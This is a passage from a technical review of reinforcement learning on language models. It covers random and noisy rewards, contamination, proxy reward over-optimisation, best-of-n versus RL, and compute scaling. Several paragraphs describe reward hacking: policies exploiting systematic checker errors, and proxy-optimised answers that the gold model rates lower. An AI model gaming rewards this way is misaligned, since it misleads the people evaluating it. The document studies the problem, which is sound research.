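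Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests random rewards and inverted ones, which reward wrong answers and penalise correct ones. It attributes the results to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pre-training data. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers.

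*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the policy's choices less varied. The review describes a third explanation based on model strength, in which the clipping bias is too small to act as a signal and some models outside the Qwen family also gain. Prompts may explain part of the disagreement. A conflicting replication left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and Qwen's scores are very sensitive to such details. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticize several reinforcement learning papers, arguing that a claimed reasoning gain should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without training.

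The best-controlled test is *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). It trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same saved rollouts, with the same random rewards and initial LoRA weights, in 16 pairs of runs with 500 updates each. The outcomes differed between the checkpoints. This difference must have come from what the checkpoints had already learned, because rollout quality and the compute for generation, scoring and updates were the same for both.

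These experiments complicate any measure of selection pressure based on how much a policy changes. Random rewards consistently increased Qwen's use of code, although they should have moved the policy in no consistent direction. In the Price equation, the covariance between code use and the change in an answer's probability would be positive, even though the reward had nothing to do with code. To attribute a change to the reward, researchers need a control run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings. For Qwen on MATH-500, correct rewards added 7.7 points over that control, about a quarter of the apparent gain. Subtracting the control's gain may understate the reward's effect, because correct rewards could also have encouraged code, and the subtraction removes gains that random rewards produce too.

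### Rewards that are partly wrong

Real reward errors usually lie between a correct checker and a coin flip. If a checker reverses each verdict with probability f, correct answers pass more often than wrong ones by

1 − 2f

At f = 40%, the difference is 20 percentage points, a fifth of what it would be without errors. For a problem with a 50% pass rate, the system would need about 25 times as many rollouts to estimate the gradient with the same precision. At f = 50%, the reward contains no information, however many rollouts the system generates.

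*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier reports that training is robust to errors, including one in which a model improved despite up to 40% random reversals. In its tests on a noisy dataset, neither adaptive clipping nor dynamic sampling did better than plain GRPO. The two sets of results may be compatible, because some signal remains with 40% reversals, and a model with strong existing tendencies may also improve for reasons unrelated to the reward.

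Systematic reward errors can be worse than random ones because the policy can learn to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* notes that whether it does depends on whether it produces answers that trigger the error. Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size. With the same amount of training, a flawed reward can therefore select strongly for cheating in one model and have little effect in another.

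### Reward gained at a given distance

Experiments with reward models vary selection pressure more systematically. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and then optimised policies against the proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts that the gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then fell. During this fall, called over-optimisation, the policy keeps raising its proxy score with answers that the gold model rates lower.

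Aouad and colleagues explain the square root with a simple model in which the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a policy is K nats from one that ignores the reward, its average gain is at most

K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive t. The lowest value of this expression gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K). A policy 2 nats away can therefore gain at most 2σ, and one 8 nats away at most 4σ. Four times the distance allows only twice the gain.

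The amount of preference data sets a second limit, σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The lower of the two limits applies. Once the data limit is lower, moving the policy further can't raise the maximum gain and may lead to over-optimisation.

To test the data limit, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and measured the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on the square root of log M, explained 99.2% of the variation, only slightly more than the 99.0% explained by a curve based on log M. Both fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root, and for the larger proxies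 the predicted curve fitted significantly better than the log M curve. The pattern also held when about a third of the preference labels were wrong.

This experiment separates selection pressure from compute unusually well because Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy. In one version, they applied best-of-n to the saved answers. In the other, they weighted each saved answer exponentially by its proxy reward, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In this version, they could vary the selection pressure by changing one number in the weighting formula, without generating more answers, scoring them again or updating a model. However, training also changes a policy in ways that reweighting saved answers doesn't capture, so the experiment can't show how actual training behaves at the same distance.

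### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL divergence

In theory, best-of-n comes very close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Suppose each answer's reward is its percentile among the policy's own answers. Best-of-4 then keeps an answer at the 80th percentile on average, with a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the original policy. The ideal policy reaches the same average reward at 0.62 nats. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that draws a random number of answers each time and comes even closer, with a KL divergence within 0.007 nats of the ideal.

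Reinforcement learning targets the same ideal policy as best-of-n but often moves further from the starting model for the same benefit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier work in which best-of-n often won more comparisons than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same KL divergence. One likely reason is that training also changes features that don't affect the reward, and those changes add to the divergence.

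Methods at the same distance can also use different amounts of compute. By the usual formula, best-of-n needs about 8,192 samples per answer to reach a distance of 8 nats, while a trained policy at that distance needs only one per answer once training is finished.

Policies trained with the same method can behave very differently at similar KL divergence from the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training that rewards varied answers but doesn't penalise distance from the reference model. KL divergence grew steadily in Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at similar KL divergence. The method was also very sensitive to the learning rate. Higher rates made the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimise rapidly, so its runs with this method used at most 10⁻⁷,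 while training with a KL penalty remained stable at 10⁻⁶.

### How much of the network changes

The number of weights that change may not be a more direct measure of the reward's effect than KL divergence. The LoRA results from Thinking Machines show that training very few parameters can be enough, but ordinary training may change more than a small part of the network.

The merging experiment by Yang and colleagues gives some evidence about ordinary training. They split each weight matrix's total change since the start of reinforcement learning into independent directions, ordered by size. To keep about 95% of the squared size of the change, they needed roughly 80% of the directions in two maths models and 70% in a coding model. The change was therefore spread over much of each matrix. Some of it may be accidental drift, since the calculation measures how large the change was, not whether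 it was useful.

Accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall with the size of the retained change. On AIME 2024, one merged maths model scored 51.7% when the merge kept 70% of the directions from its more accurate source, and 54.2% when it kept 80%. The difference is three answers out of 120 and could be noise, but accuracy also rose and fell across the other settings tested. A second merged maths model averaged 65.1% with 13% fewer tokens than its more accurate source, which averaged 63.3%. These results concern capability rather than selection pressure.

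### Returns to more reinforcement learning compute

Studies of longer training measure capability almost exclusively. According to Cheng and colleagues, ScaleRL, a 2025 project on how reinforcement learning improves with compute, found that reward follows an S-shaped curve if the problem mixture stays fixed. The same amount of extra compute can therefore increase reward a lot in the middle of a run and very little near the end. A flat curve isn't enough to determine the selection pressure, because the policy may have stopped changing once its rewards no longer varied, or it may still be changing in ways that don't affect the reward.

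In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns to compute from charts OpenAI published for the reasoning models o1 and o3. The models' scores on AIME problems rose with the logarithm of compute, but half as steeply for reinforcement learning compute as for compute used while answering. Using 100 times as much compute for answering typically raised a score from 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that the same gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A curve covering both models supports this estimate, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold.

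Ord links the poor returns to how little information a reward provides per FLOP. One objection is that a constant shortage would only shift the curve along a logarithmic axis. To flatten the curve, the information per FLOP would have to keep falling during training. This could happen if answers get longer as training proceeds, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000.

If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. Using 100 times as much compute then allows only 10 times as many steps, which could halve the slope. Ord agrees that longer answers are probably part of the explanation.

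Another objection is that reinforcement learning may give a model some abilities that no amount of extra thinking would, so an exchange rate between the two understates the value of training. Ord replies that much of this value comes from teaching models to use longer answers, which developers must then pay for each time someone uses the model. Both arguments are about test scores and costs, not how strongly the reward changes the model.
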